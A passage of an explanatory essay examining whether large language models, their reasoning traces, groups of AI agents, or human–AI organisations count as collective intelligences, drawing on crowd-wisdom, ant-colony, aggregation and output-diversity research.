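# Whether large language models count as collective intelligences

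## What is being asked, and of which system

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems by combining its members' efforts. Researchers have studied it in ant colonies, fish schools, juries, work teams and online projects such as Wikipedia. A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. The idea of collective intelligence could apply to LLMs in several ways. Millions of people wrote the text from which a model learns. Many models now write out long passages of reasoning before they answer, and some of those passages read like a debate. Companies also run several copies of a model side by side as a team. Some theorists hold that all intelligence is collective, even that of a single brain. Whether an LLM counts as a collective intelligence therefore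 depends on which of these systems the question is about and what the term is taken to require.

### From a trained model to a group of agents

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024), a survey of LLMs and artificial life, describes this procedure.

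The calculation runs through a neural network, which is made of layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and training sets these weights. The network predicts the next token of a real passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The resulting trained model is a fixed set of numbers.

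An instance is one running copy of a trained model, with its own input text and task. Thousands of instances can run from the same weights at once, and none has access to what the others read or write unless somebody connects them. Instances differ in what their context windows contain. A context window is the limited amount of text an instance can take into account at once, and Nisioti and colleagues describe an LLM's internal state as entirely a function of its current contents. Two instances with identical input can still produce different text, because the program draws tokens at random. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) treats this randomness as the feature that lets a researcher collect varied estimates from LLMs.

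Many current models produce a chain of thought, a written series of intermediate steps, before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, gave reasons against the pencil and the candle, and answered "coffee bean". A single instance produces both the steps and the answer. It computes each line from the text before it, so a later step can correct an earlier one.

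Developers turn an instance into an AI agent by giving it a goal in ordinary language and connecting it to software, known as scaffolding, that provides tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. An AI group consists of several instances, of the same model or different ones, that work on a joint task. One instance might plan, another write code and a third review it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent in such a team as working from its own context, seeing only part of what the others are doing and learning the rest through messages.

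The question about collective intelligence can therefore concern any of four systems:

- the trained model, before anyone runs it;
- a single chain of reasoning, written by one instance;
- an AI group;
- an organisation that contains both people and AI, such as a company whose staff set tasks for agents and check the results.

Everyday talk of "the AI" doesn't distinguish between these. Even an ordinary chatbot is more than a trained model. ChatGPT, to use the safety report's example, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

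An answer for one candidate system may not hold for another. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, call a single LLM "a static artefact" and find adaptation, coordination and the formation of norms only where many agents interact. They compare the agents to cells, which are each complicated inside but shape the organism's behaviour mainly through their effects on one another. But they ask whether such systems are lifelike. A trained model with no group dynamics of its own could still hold the pooled results of a group that had them.

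### Three senses of the term

In the performance sense, a group is collectively intelligent when it does better on a task than its members would working apart. O'Bryan, Beier and Salas (2020), in *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence…*, use a narrower definition, in which the improvement has to come from interaction between the members. Whether a group meets either definition depends on what "working apart" means. A group of monkeys has several chances to open a box where a lone monkey has one, so *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* compared real groups with "virtual" groups, made by pooling the scores of animals that had faced the problems alone. The real groups still solved more problems, and solved them faster. For AI groups, *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes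 comparing the group with one agent that has the same total computing budget.

In a second sense, a collective intelligence is a group agent, meaning a group that has beliefs and goals of its own, distinct from those of its members, and acts on them. A committee, for example, may hold to a policy that none of its members would have picked alone. Philosophers disagree about what makes a group an agent, but competence isn't required, since a group agent can pursue its goals badly, just as a person can.

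The third sense, here the many-parts sense, is problem-solving spread over many simple parts, none of which handles the whole problem. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, define collective intelligence as the intelligence of a group of "primarily simple individuals". Nisioti and colleagues define it as complex behaviour that emerges from simple local interactions. That definition is too loose on its own, because it would include a traffic jam. The behaviour must also solve a problem. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *A Survey of Collective Intelligence*, specify the problem with a "world utility", a score for the behaviour of the whole system, which in their case is a large collection of learning programs with little or no central control. The score may come entirely from outside the system. Their example is a capitalist economy, which an observer can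 rate by its gross domestic product although real economies have no such externally imposed goal. An economy can therefore solve a problem in the many-parts sense without being a group agent.

The performance sense measures how much members gain by working as a group, and even very able members may gain nothing. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) tested ants and people, alone and in groups, on moving a large load through a complicated space to a target. Groups of ants did better than single ants, while people did better alone, as Nautilus reported in *The Collective Power of Ants*. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, a group of people who could communicate performed about as well as its average member. Yet Ofer Feinerman, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that a single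 person solves the puzzle more easily than a large group of ants.

### Five test cases

**The average of a crowd's guesses.** Visitors to a livestock show in the west of England paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported a median guess of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the working papers and corrected both figures. The median of the 787 usable cards was 1,208 lb, the ox weighed 1,197 lb, and the mean of the guesses was also 1,197 lb. An identity that holds for any set of guesses accounts for part of this success:

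average of (guess − truth)² = (mean − truth)² + average of (guess − mean)²

The last term cannot be negative, so the squared error of the mean is never larger than the average squared error of the guesses. In Galton's data the mean had no error and the guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so the typical individual error (the root-mean-square) was also about 62 lb. The crowd easily passes the performance test against its average member, but not against its best. O'Bryan and colleagues write that the median came much closer than any individual guess, but Wallis found that one competitor had guessed exactly 1,197 lb.

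The crowd is not a group agent, because Galton worked out its "judgment" afterwards from borrowed cards and nobody acted on it. When a group answers several linked questions, a judgment formed this way may not even be coherent. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's third figure is the product of the first two. The medians are 106,000 euros, 26 million workers and 2,900 billion euros, but 106,000 times 26 million is 2,756 billion. The panel's figures are therefore inconsistent, even though each expert's are consistent. The example shows that taking medians is not enough to make a group agent. It does not rule out group agents, because other ways of combining estimates can avoid the inconsistency. Galton's crowd also does not qualify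 in the many-parts sense, because every competitor tackled the whole problem and nothing passed between them.

Acorn ants live in hollow acorns and nuts, in colonies of around 80 workers on average, and have to move when a nest becomes unsuitable. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (Chan, Weinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how they choose a new one. Scouts inspect possible sites and lead nest-mates to the ones they prefer, starting sooner for better sites. Once the number of ants at a site passes a threshold, the recruiters generally switch to carrying the rest of the colony there. The colony can therefore choose among several sites without any ant having to compare them. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model in which each ant only accepts or rejects the site it is in, and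 the model reproduces the choices of real colonies.

That is a very clear case of the many-parts sense. Colonies also have some claim to be collective intelligences in the performance sense, since single ants took longer than colonies to settle on a nest in earlier experiments that Chan and colleagues cite. Group agency is harder to judge. In two of Chan's tests, the colonies almost always chose the darker nest, whatever its other features, which looks like a steady preference. But each ant may have the same preference, in which case the colony has no goal distinct from those of its members.

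A library holds the work of thousands of authors and lets a reader answer questions they otherwise could not. But the reader does the answering, and the books do not act on one another or on anything else. In *Can Simple Transmission Chains Foster Collective Intelligence in Binary-Choice Tasks?*, Moussaïd and Seyed Yahosseini (2016) distinguish three ways for a group to solve a problem, using the example of ten people and a jigsaw puzzle. The ten can each submit a solution for an organiser to combine, discuss the puzzle around a table, or pass it along so that each person improves on what the last one left. They call the third method indirect interaction and find it in Wikipedia and in the nest-building of insects, where each contributor responds to the current state of the shared product.

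Authors who read and answer earlier authors interact in much the same way, so the literature as an activity may well be collectively intelligent. The stock of books is the record of that activity and is not collectively intelligent in any of the three senses. (The trustees and staff who run the library are a different system, and might be a group agent.) Like the stock of books, a trained model is fixed and derives from many writers. But an instance of the model computes new text, while a library can only supply text it already holds.

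**A firm.** *Swarms can be rational* contrasts organisations with swarms, whose members are essentially anonymous and replaceable and can interact with only a few others. When a collective grows too large for its members to manage that way, they may form hierarchies and divisions. A firm has both. It also has procedures for adopting a budget and for keeping to a contract after the people who signed it have left, which makes it the most plausible group agent of the five. But adding people does not always improve its performance. The software engineer Frederick Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. A firm is at best a partial case in the many-parts sense, since its members are not simple and some of them have the job of looking at the whole.

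**Several statistical models whose outputs are averaged.** Forecasters have widely accepted the value of combining forecasts since a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, according to Wallis. Suppose three models predict inflation of 3, 4 and 5 per cent, and the true figure is 8. Their squared errors are 25, 16 and 9, which average 16.7. The mean forecast of 4 has a squared error of 16. Averaging helps, as the identity guarantees whenever the models disagree, but only slightly, because all three forecasts were too low. The set of models passes the same weak performance test as Galton's crowd and fails in the other two senses for the same reasons. Since averaging helps even with three equations, which do not form a society, a better average from several instances of an LLM is no evidence that those instances form one.

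### Aggregation and distributed computing

Dietrich and List define an aggregation rule as a function that takes individuals' judgments and returns one judgment for the group. The definition covers both a clerk who works out a median and animals that vote by moving. In an example from O'Bryan and colleagues, each fish in a school swims towards its own rough estimate of where a target lies while trying to stay with the others, and the school moves in the average direction. A clerk might compute the same direction from the same estimates, but the fish do the combining themselves by changing course in response to one another.

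In mere aggregation, the members contribute what they would have contributed had they never met. This can produce collective intelligence in the performance sense, but it doesn't support a claim in either of the other senses. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes groups that only average their parts from groups with synergy, meaning information that several parts carry jointly and none carries alone. Both kinds of AI group exist. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* pools independent estimates, and notes that most earlier research in its field on systems of several LLMs dealt with delegating and coordinating tasks instead.

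Distributed computing, the practice of dividing a computation among several machines, is a different thing again. Mieczkowski and colleagues list four properties that AI groups share with it. The agents or machines work from local information, communicate by messages, run at the same time and sometimes fail. What such a division mainly buys is capacity and time. Amdahl's law gives the limit on the time saved. If a fraction *p* of a job can run in parallel on *s* machines, then

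speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

so a job that is half sequential can never run more than twice as fast, however many machines share it. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave one to five instances of the same model a set of twenty coding subtasks. Larger groups finished sooner when eighteen of the subtasks were independent of one another, and gained almost nothing when sixteen of them were interdependent. Finishing sooner is a collective gain if speed is the measure. The code may be no better than what one instance would have written by itself.

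The same researchers acknowledge that the likeness has limits. Machines in a network exchange messages in a fixed format, and engineers usually assume that the machines fail in well-defined ways. Instances exchange ordinary language, which can be misread, and their errors can lie in the meaning of what they write. An AI group is therefore always a distributed computation, and may be much more. But a distributed computation is not always a group, since the calculation for one instance of a large model commonly runs across several chips, which nobody counts as a team.

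With four candidates and three senses there are twelve separate questions, and a yes to one of them settles none of the rest.

| Candidate | Performance sense | Group agent | Many-parts sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Are the writers of its training text its members, and does it outdo them? | Can a fixed set of numbers have goals before anyone runs it? | Do the units of the network count as parts that solve a problem together? |
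| One chain of reasoning | Does an exchange of viewpoints in the text improve the answer? | Are the viewpoints distinct enough to be members of anything? | Are the viewpoints separate parts, or one instance at different moments? |
| AI group | Do the instances do better together than apart, at equal cost? | Does the group pursue goals distinct from those of its instances? | Is each instance simple enough, and confined to a piece of the problem? |
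| Organisation of people and AI | Does it do better than its people or its AI would alone? | Do its goals outlast a change of staff and of models? | Does any person or instance handle the whole problem? |

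## A trained model as the pooled writing of many people

A common argument for calling a trained model a collective intelligence starts from the origin of its training text:

1. Millions of people wrote the text on which developers train a large model.
2. Training combines their writing into a single set of weights.
3. The resulting model can do things that none of the writers could do alone.
4. Anything that combines the work of many people and outdoes each of them is a collective intelligence.

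The claim about authorship needs only two small corrections. First, people also shape a model by rating its outputs. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, put the number of these raters in the tens of thousands. Second, some of the training text comes from machines. Dron (2024), in *The collective ochlotecture of large language models*, points out that recent models learn from users' exchanges with earlier versions, and expects machine-written text to make up a growing share of the training data.

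Some researchers who link LLMs with collective intelligence would not take the conclusion this far. In a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Jason Burton and 27 colleagues describe LLMs as both tools and products of collective intelligence, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *New Paper Articulates How Large Language Models Are Changing Collective Intelligence Forever*. A product of collective intelligence, such as a library's stock of books, need not be a collective intelligence itself.

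### How training combines the text

In pre-training, the algorithm penalises the network according to the probability it gave to the token that really came next. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a confident wrong prediction costs a great deal. Suppose that a question comes up many times in the training text, and that 60 per cent of writers answer A, 30 per cent B and 10 per cent C. A model that gives these answers the probabilities *a*, *b* and *c* has an average loss of

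loss = −(0.6 log *a* + 0.3 log *b* + 0.1 log *c*)

With natural logarithms, a model that gives each answer a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10. A model that puts 90 per cent on A and 5 per cent on each of the others has a loss of 1.26. The lowest possible loss is 0.90, which a model reaches only by matching the writers' shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Matching the shares minimises the loss for any set of shares, because the loss is the sum of the entropy of the writers' answers and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy measures how much the answers vary, which the model cannot change. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers' shares, and is zero only when the two match. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes LLMs as probability models fitted to reproduce the distribution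 of the training text.

These are shares of text, not people, so someone who posts the same opinion a hundred times counts a hundred times, and someone who never publishes doesn't count at all. Few questions recur in exactly the same words, so a model has to treat differently worded passages as similar and pool what follows them. Shalizi likens this to "partial pooling" in statistics. It lets a model give a sensible answer to a new prompt, but it also means ignoring some differences between cases. The answer also depends on how the prompt is worded, because the model predicts what tends to follow that particular text. If specialists phrase a question differently from everyone else, using their phrasing may produce their answer.

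At its lowest loss, then, the model preserves the writers' disagreement. How much of it a user sees depends on the rule for drawing tokens. A setting called temperature, *T*, raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5 this means squaring them: 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, or about 78, 20 and 2 per cent after rescaling. Another common rule, top-p sampling, keeps only the likeliest options until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. If each answer is a single token, the rules have these effects:

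| Rule for choosing an answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the model's own probabilities | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Always take the likeliest | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Always taking a model's most likely answer amounts to a plurality vote in which prolific writers have more votes. This works well when the most common answer is right. But if only a knowledgeable minority gives the right answer, and the model assigns it a 10% chance, sampling from the model's probabilities produces it one time in ten, while always taking the most likely answer never does.

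Training a model to match the distribution of people's guesses does not average them. Suppose half the visitors to Galton's livestock show had guessed 1,100 lb and half 1,300 lb. Their mean would be 1,200 lb, which nobody guessed. A model that matched the distribution would give each guess a probability of one half, so any single output would be either 1,100 or 1,300 lb. The high and low errors would cancel only if somebody drew many outputs and averaged them.

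A market price is even less like a trained model. A trader who thinks a price is too low can buy, which pushes the price up, and other traders see the change and respond. Traders also lose money when they are wrong, so they have a reason to stay out of markets they know little about. The writers of training text have no stake in the model's predictions and cannot correct them during training. They can respond to a finished model, but their responses can only affect a later one. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi note that the most advanced LLMs cost so much to train that developers update them only at long intervals.

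Training therefore combines what people wrote, and a user of the model benefits from the combination, but the aggregation is loose. An aggregation rule in Dietrich and List's sense returns one judgment for the group, whereas pre-training produces a probability distribution over possible answers, and the answer a user gets depends partly on the temperature setting.

### Does the model outdo its writers?

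Probably no single contributor to a model's training text could help with as wide a range of tasks as the model can. The same model can draft a job application and write a regular expression, which is a pattern for searching text. When it writes the regular expression, Shalizi says, it is mediating between the user and the people who used to post on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers.

Breadth alone is a weak test, because a library has it too. A fairer test, in line with the marmoset study, is whether a model does better than a search of the same texts. It often does. Farrell and colleagues point out that an LLM can turn ornate prose into plain language or a simple argument into flowery metaphors, and that such operations on a whole body of culture were previously impractical. A search engine can find an explanation of a tax rule and a children's story, but it cannot rewrite the explanation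 in the style of the story.

Even so, the gain comes from the training and from the computation that an instance performs, not from anything the writers do for one another. Shalizi borrows a related distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which belongs to a living individual, and intellect, which is what intelligent people have stored up in shared forms such as the alphabet. Millions of people can learn the alphabet although they could never have invented it. On Shalizi's view, large models offer access to stored intellect in the form of the formulas, templates and conventions of countless traditions. This description fits the trained model better than it fits a running instance, which can apply a convention to a case that no writer considered.

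### Whether the writers form a collective

In January 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried out Logic Theorist, their theorem-proving program, before they had a computer to run it on. According to Simon's account, quoted by Shalizi, they wrote the program's components on index cards and handed them out to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one subroutine, or supplied one part of the memory, whenever the routine above called for it. The group proved the theorems it was given, although nobody needed to understand the whole proof.

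Those people were plainly parts of the system, because each one's output became another's input. The writers of training text are not connected in this way. Two people whose posts end up in the same training run may never learn of each other, and neither reacts to the other through the model. Most writers do not know they are contributing.

One fair reply is that collective intelligence doesn't require interaction, since Galton's crowd passed the performance test without it. On that reading, the writers and the model qualify in much the same way as the visitors and the mean of their guesses, but with no stronger a claim. The model does not qualify through its writers under O'Bryan and colleagues' narrower definition, which requires interaction.

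A better reply is that the writers had interacted before training began, for instance by answering earlier authors. They also share a language, which *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) treats as both a product of human collective intelligence and an influence on it. A vocabulary passes on categories that earlier speakers worked out, so no one has to discover them again. On that account, the intelligence of LLMs, like that of any individual person, depends on the mental work of countless people.

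*Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) puts this reply into mathematical form. It treats language as a "collective world model", a description of the world that a society builds up from what its members perceive and do. Each sentence *m* is then a sample from a distribution that depends on all those perceptions and actions:

*m* ~ *q*(*m* | everyone's observations and actions)

An LLM is trained only on the sentences, not on the observations or the actions. It learns to approximate *p*(*m*), the overall distribution from which the sentences come, so training implicitly models the output of the whole social process.

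The mathematics supports a claim about what the model has learned, but it doesn't make the model an instance of the process, just as a weather service's computers can model the output of the atmosphere without being an atmosphere. The idea of a society's shared inference also suggests more agreement than text contains. In the example above, the society has not worked out whether A, B or C is right, and the model records the split without resolving it. *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (2026) calls the pooled experience that models draw on "collective empiricism", but denies that a human collective has thereby reached a unified understanding or become a definite subject with a position and responsibilities.

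Dron goes further towards calling a model a collective. He coined "ochlotecture", from the Greek for "multitude" and "builder", to mean the structures and processes that connect groups of people. He holds that a collective gathers information from the actions of its members, processes it and presents the result. An LLM takes in text and prompts, transforms them and returns new text, which affects its users. But these conditions are easy to meet. A national statistics office would meet them, and Dron applies the term "collective apps" to tag clouds, which display the most popular labels on a website, and to systems that recommend products based on other customers' choices.

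He also sets a stricter condition, taken from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, that a collective must be a whole that exists for its parts and by means of them. A single trained model does not meet this condition, because the writers who supplied the text do not depend on the model, and nothing they do afterwards changes its weights. The longer cycle that Dron describes comes closer to meeting it. People learn from a model, write differently as a result, and their new writing helps train the next one. If that cycle is a collective, each trained model is only one part of it, along with the users, writers and developers.

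### Models as cultural and social technologies

Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, who come from political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, place LLMs in a different category. They see large models as both cultural and social technologies. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, give people access to what others have worked out. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, condense what many people know or want into something others can act on.

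Farrell and Shalizi develop the second half of this view through the idea of coarse-graining, which means summarizing a complex situation by keeping some features and discarding the rest. Macaques, for instance, exchange signals of subordination, and the troop arrives at a rough consensus about who would win a fight with whom. Each monkey can then decide whether to fight or submit without remembering every past encounter. Human societies are too large for that, so they rely on impersonal summaries such as prices and census categories. Farrell and Shalizi build on Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human attention. They call LLMs "no more than" coarse-grainings of their training text, adjusted to seem more natural and to carry out more complex tasks. They add that LLMs are "no less" than that, because people could not previously use such a summary by asking it questions.

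Every coarse-graining loses information, and the loss can favour one group over another. Farrell and Shalizi's example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Standard grades let buyers purchase grain without inspecting it, which made a national market possible. But the grades were broad, so the owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, could mix just enough good grain into poorer grain for the whole lot to pass as the better grade. The farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how.

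Training causes a language model to lose some information. Farrell and Shalizi argue that a statistical model that does well on average tends to do worse in rare situations, which hurts small groups and anyone with a new kind of problem. Burton and his colleagues have a similar worry that if an LLM leaves out minority views, its users may believe a norm has wider support than it does, according to the Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*. In the example of A, B and C, a person who only sees A can't know that four writers in ten disagreed.

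On this view, the social relation runs from the writers to the model's user rather than among the writers. Farrell and colleagues say that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in a "technically mediated relationship" with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. People with access to the model and its training text can even trace such connections using influence functions, which estimate how much a given training document affected a given output. The writers do not learn what the user asked, and they learn nothing from one another. A reader has the same relation with the writers in a library, except that the reader usually knows who wrote the book.

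The same researchers deny that large models are agents in the making. People and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs and form new goals, whereas a model, they argue, samples text from a distribution. Shalizi adds that a model asked to behave as an agent only produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. This is convincing about a trained model before anyone runs it, because it does nothing and so cannot pursue a goal. It is less convincing about an instance that developers have connected to tools. If text that describes an agent's next step causes a program to take that step, and the result shapes what the instance writes next, the system is acting on its surroundings. The way it produces text does not settle whether it has goals. Farrell and colleagues allow that an artificial system could in principle have the abilities of an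 agent.

Dron writes that LLMs have no intentions or values of their own, apart from those that come from their training data and developers. Yet he recommends treating them as "fellow agents rather than tools", partly because he thinks this would help people preserve their own agency. His recommendation is more advice about how to live with these systems than evidence that a model is a group agent.

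If the technology view is right, a trained model is, like prices and census tables, something a human collective uses. Farrell and Shalizi borrow the economic historian Brad DeLong's phrase "anthology intelligence" for what people become when markets, bureaucracies and democracy allow them to use accumulated knowledge together. The intelligence in that phrase belongs to the people and their institutions. The view is persuasive about the writers, but it leaves open whether the network's units form a collective in the many-parts sense. While an instance runs, a very large number of simple units together produce each prediction, and none of them handles the whole problem. Those units would be the collective's members, and the argument would apply equally to a network trained on photographs of galaxies instead of people's writing.

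### How far later training narrows the answers

Pre-training aims to match the distribution of the writers' text, but the models people use have usually been post-trained too. Shalizi notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback aims to some extent at a different distribution. The further post-training moves a model from the writers' distribution, the weaker the case for treating its answers as theirs.

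Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied how varied the answers of finished models are. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations with a chatbot, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the lists were. A value near 1 means that two texts are very close. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Alibaba models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

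Two answers to the same request share a topic even when their ideas differ, so a score of 0.8 is less extreme than it looks beside the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by random pairs of answers to different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. Much of the apparent sameness thus comes from answering the same request, although the answers in the original study still passed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

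The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time, where the answers appeared to form two clusters, around a river and a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 models, most of them newer, and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. A river was the dominant image, appearing in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers, while a weaver appeared in 13.6 per cent, alongside many rarer images. In 2,150 answers that the original researchers had collected, the river's share was 90.2 per cent. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

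Nobody knows whether 80 or 90 per cent is too much, because neither team has measured how many people would compare time to a river, a comparison that goes back to antiquity. If most people would, the models are aggregating faithfully, but if few would, something in the training has exaggerated a common answer. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human participants but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the repetition arises in pre-training, in post-training or elsewhere.

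Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) give a clearer answer about post-training in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They compared versions of a single model family, Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, summaries, stories and questions about contested values, and measured diversity as the average distance between embeddings. Every version received the same prompts, so the similarity that comes from sharing a prompt cannot by itself explain a change in diversity between versions.

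The version that writes out its reasoning kept 38 per cent of the diversity of the pre-trained model, and the version that answers directly kept 34 per cent. By another measure, the number of effectively different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Most of the loss in the reasoning version came at the first stage of post-training, which alone removed 62 per cent of the diversity. In that stage, the model learned from about 2.3 million worked examples written by just two other models. A third version, which went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, kept 93 per cent.

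Some of this narrowing is an improvement, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different wrong answers. On a test of school mathematics, the pre-trained model was right 56 per cent of the time and the reasoning version 93 per cent. To separate the removal of errors from other losses of diversity, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct outputs only. On one coding test, less than 10 per cent of the loss remained, so nearly all of it had come from removing errors. On the mathematics tests, 57 to 64 per cent remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent. On stories, which have no correct answer, the two finished versions lost 63 per cent of their diversity, although a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to those of the pre-trained model more than 97 per cent of the time. The reasoning version lost even more,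 78 per cent, when it answered questions on which people's values differ.

These results come from fairly small models of one family, and other developers may use broader examples. A model with a narrower range of outputs may still be able to give other answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Rewording the prompt seems to make a model's rarer answers more common without restoring the range of the people who wrote its training text.

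The narrowing also limits what a user can gain by asking the same model several times. On the school mathematics test, taking the most frequent of 16 answers improved the pre-trained model's score by 24 per cent but the reasoning version's by only 0.4 per cent, because the reasoning version's answers were nearly all alike. On a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, taking the most frequent answer made every version less accurate, because the models' answers had converged on the misconception.

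## Many voices inside one chain of reasoning

Post-training narrows the range of answers a model gives, but the reasoning it writes before an answer can still contain questions, objections and changes of mind. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that such passages work like a group discussion. They call this a society of thought, meaning text that simulates an exchange among several perspectives. In their view, this exchange helps explain why reasoning models are more accurate, beyond the effect of the extra computation. They also draw a parallel with collective intelligence in human groups. If the parallel holds, one instance working alone might count as a collective.

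### Counting conversational behaviour

Kim and colleagues had every model in their study reason in writing before answering 8,262 problems from six standard benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length. DeepSeek-V3 shares a pre-trained model with R1, and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct shares one with QwQ, but neither had that training.

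The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, then counted four behaviours in each trace (the written reasoning for one problem). Question answering means posing a question and later answering it. A perspective shift is a move to a different idea or approach. A conflict of perspectives is a disagreement or correction, such as "Wait, that can't be right". Reconciliation combines conflicting views into one.

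Longer traces are more likely to contain each of these behaviours, and reasoning models write longer traces. Kim and colleagues therefore compared models on the same problem and adjusted for the logarithm of the word count. The table gives the percentage-point difference in the share of traces that showed each behaviour more than once. The last column is an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two raters agree perfectly.

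| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B | Agreement of AI judge and human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | +34.5 | +45.9 | 0.63 |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 | 0.74 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 (not significant) | +29.3 | 0.86 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 | 0.66 |

Most of these differences are large, but the difference in conflict is small, which matters because conflict is the behaviour most like a debate. R1's traces contained 3.2 conflicts on average and V3's 1.5, but the gap almost disappears after adjusting for length. The difference is clearer under a second coding scheme, which the sociologist Robert Bales devised for small groups. R1's traces were 16 points more likely to show negative roles, a category that covers disagreement, antagonism and tension. However, antagonism was practically absent, and the most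 common of the three was tension, which includes expressions of uncertainty. R1's writing is certainly more hesitant and self-questioning than V3's, but whether it is more argumentative depends on the measure.

The behaviours were also more common on harder problems. Traces on graduate-level science questions contained about six conflicts each, compared with one for every two traces on simple true-or-false logic problems. This fits the idea that models use conversation when a problem requires it, but hard problems also cause more false starts, and a false start followed by a correction counts as a conflict.

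### From phrases to speakers

Kim and colleagues had the judge divide each trace among distinct perspectives. The judge filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each perspective and wrote a short description of that perspective's expertise. It found five perspectives in R1's reasoning about a chemistry problem, including a planner and a disagreeable "critical verifier". It found seven when R1 was asked to reword a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire. For V3, it found one perspective on each task. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, estimates from one of the study's charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per trace and the other models 1.4. The reasoning models' perspectives also differed more from one another in expertise and in every personality trait except conscientiousness.

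To check the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82 per cent of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four.

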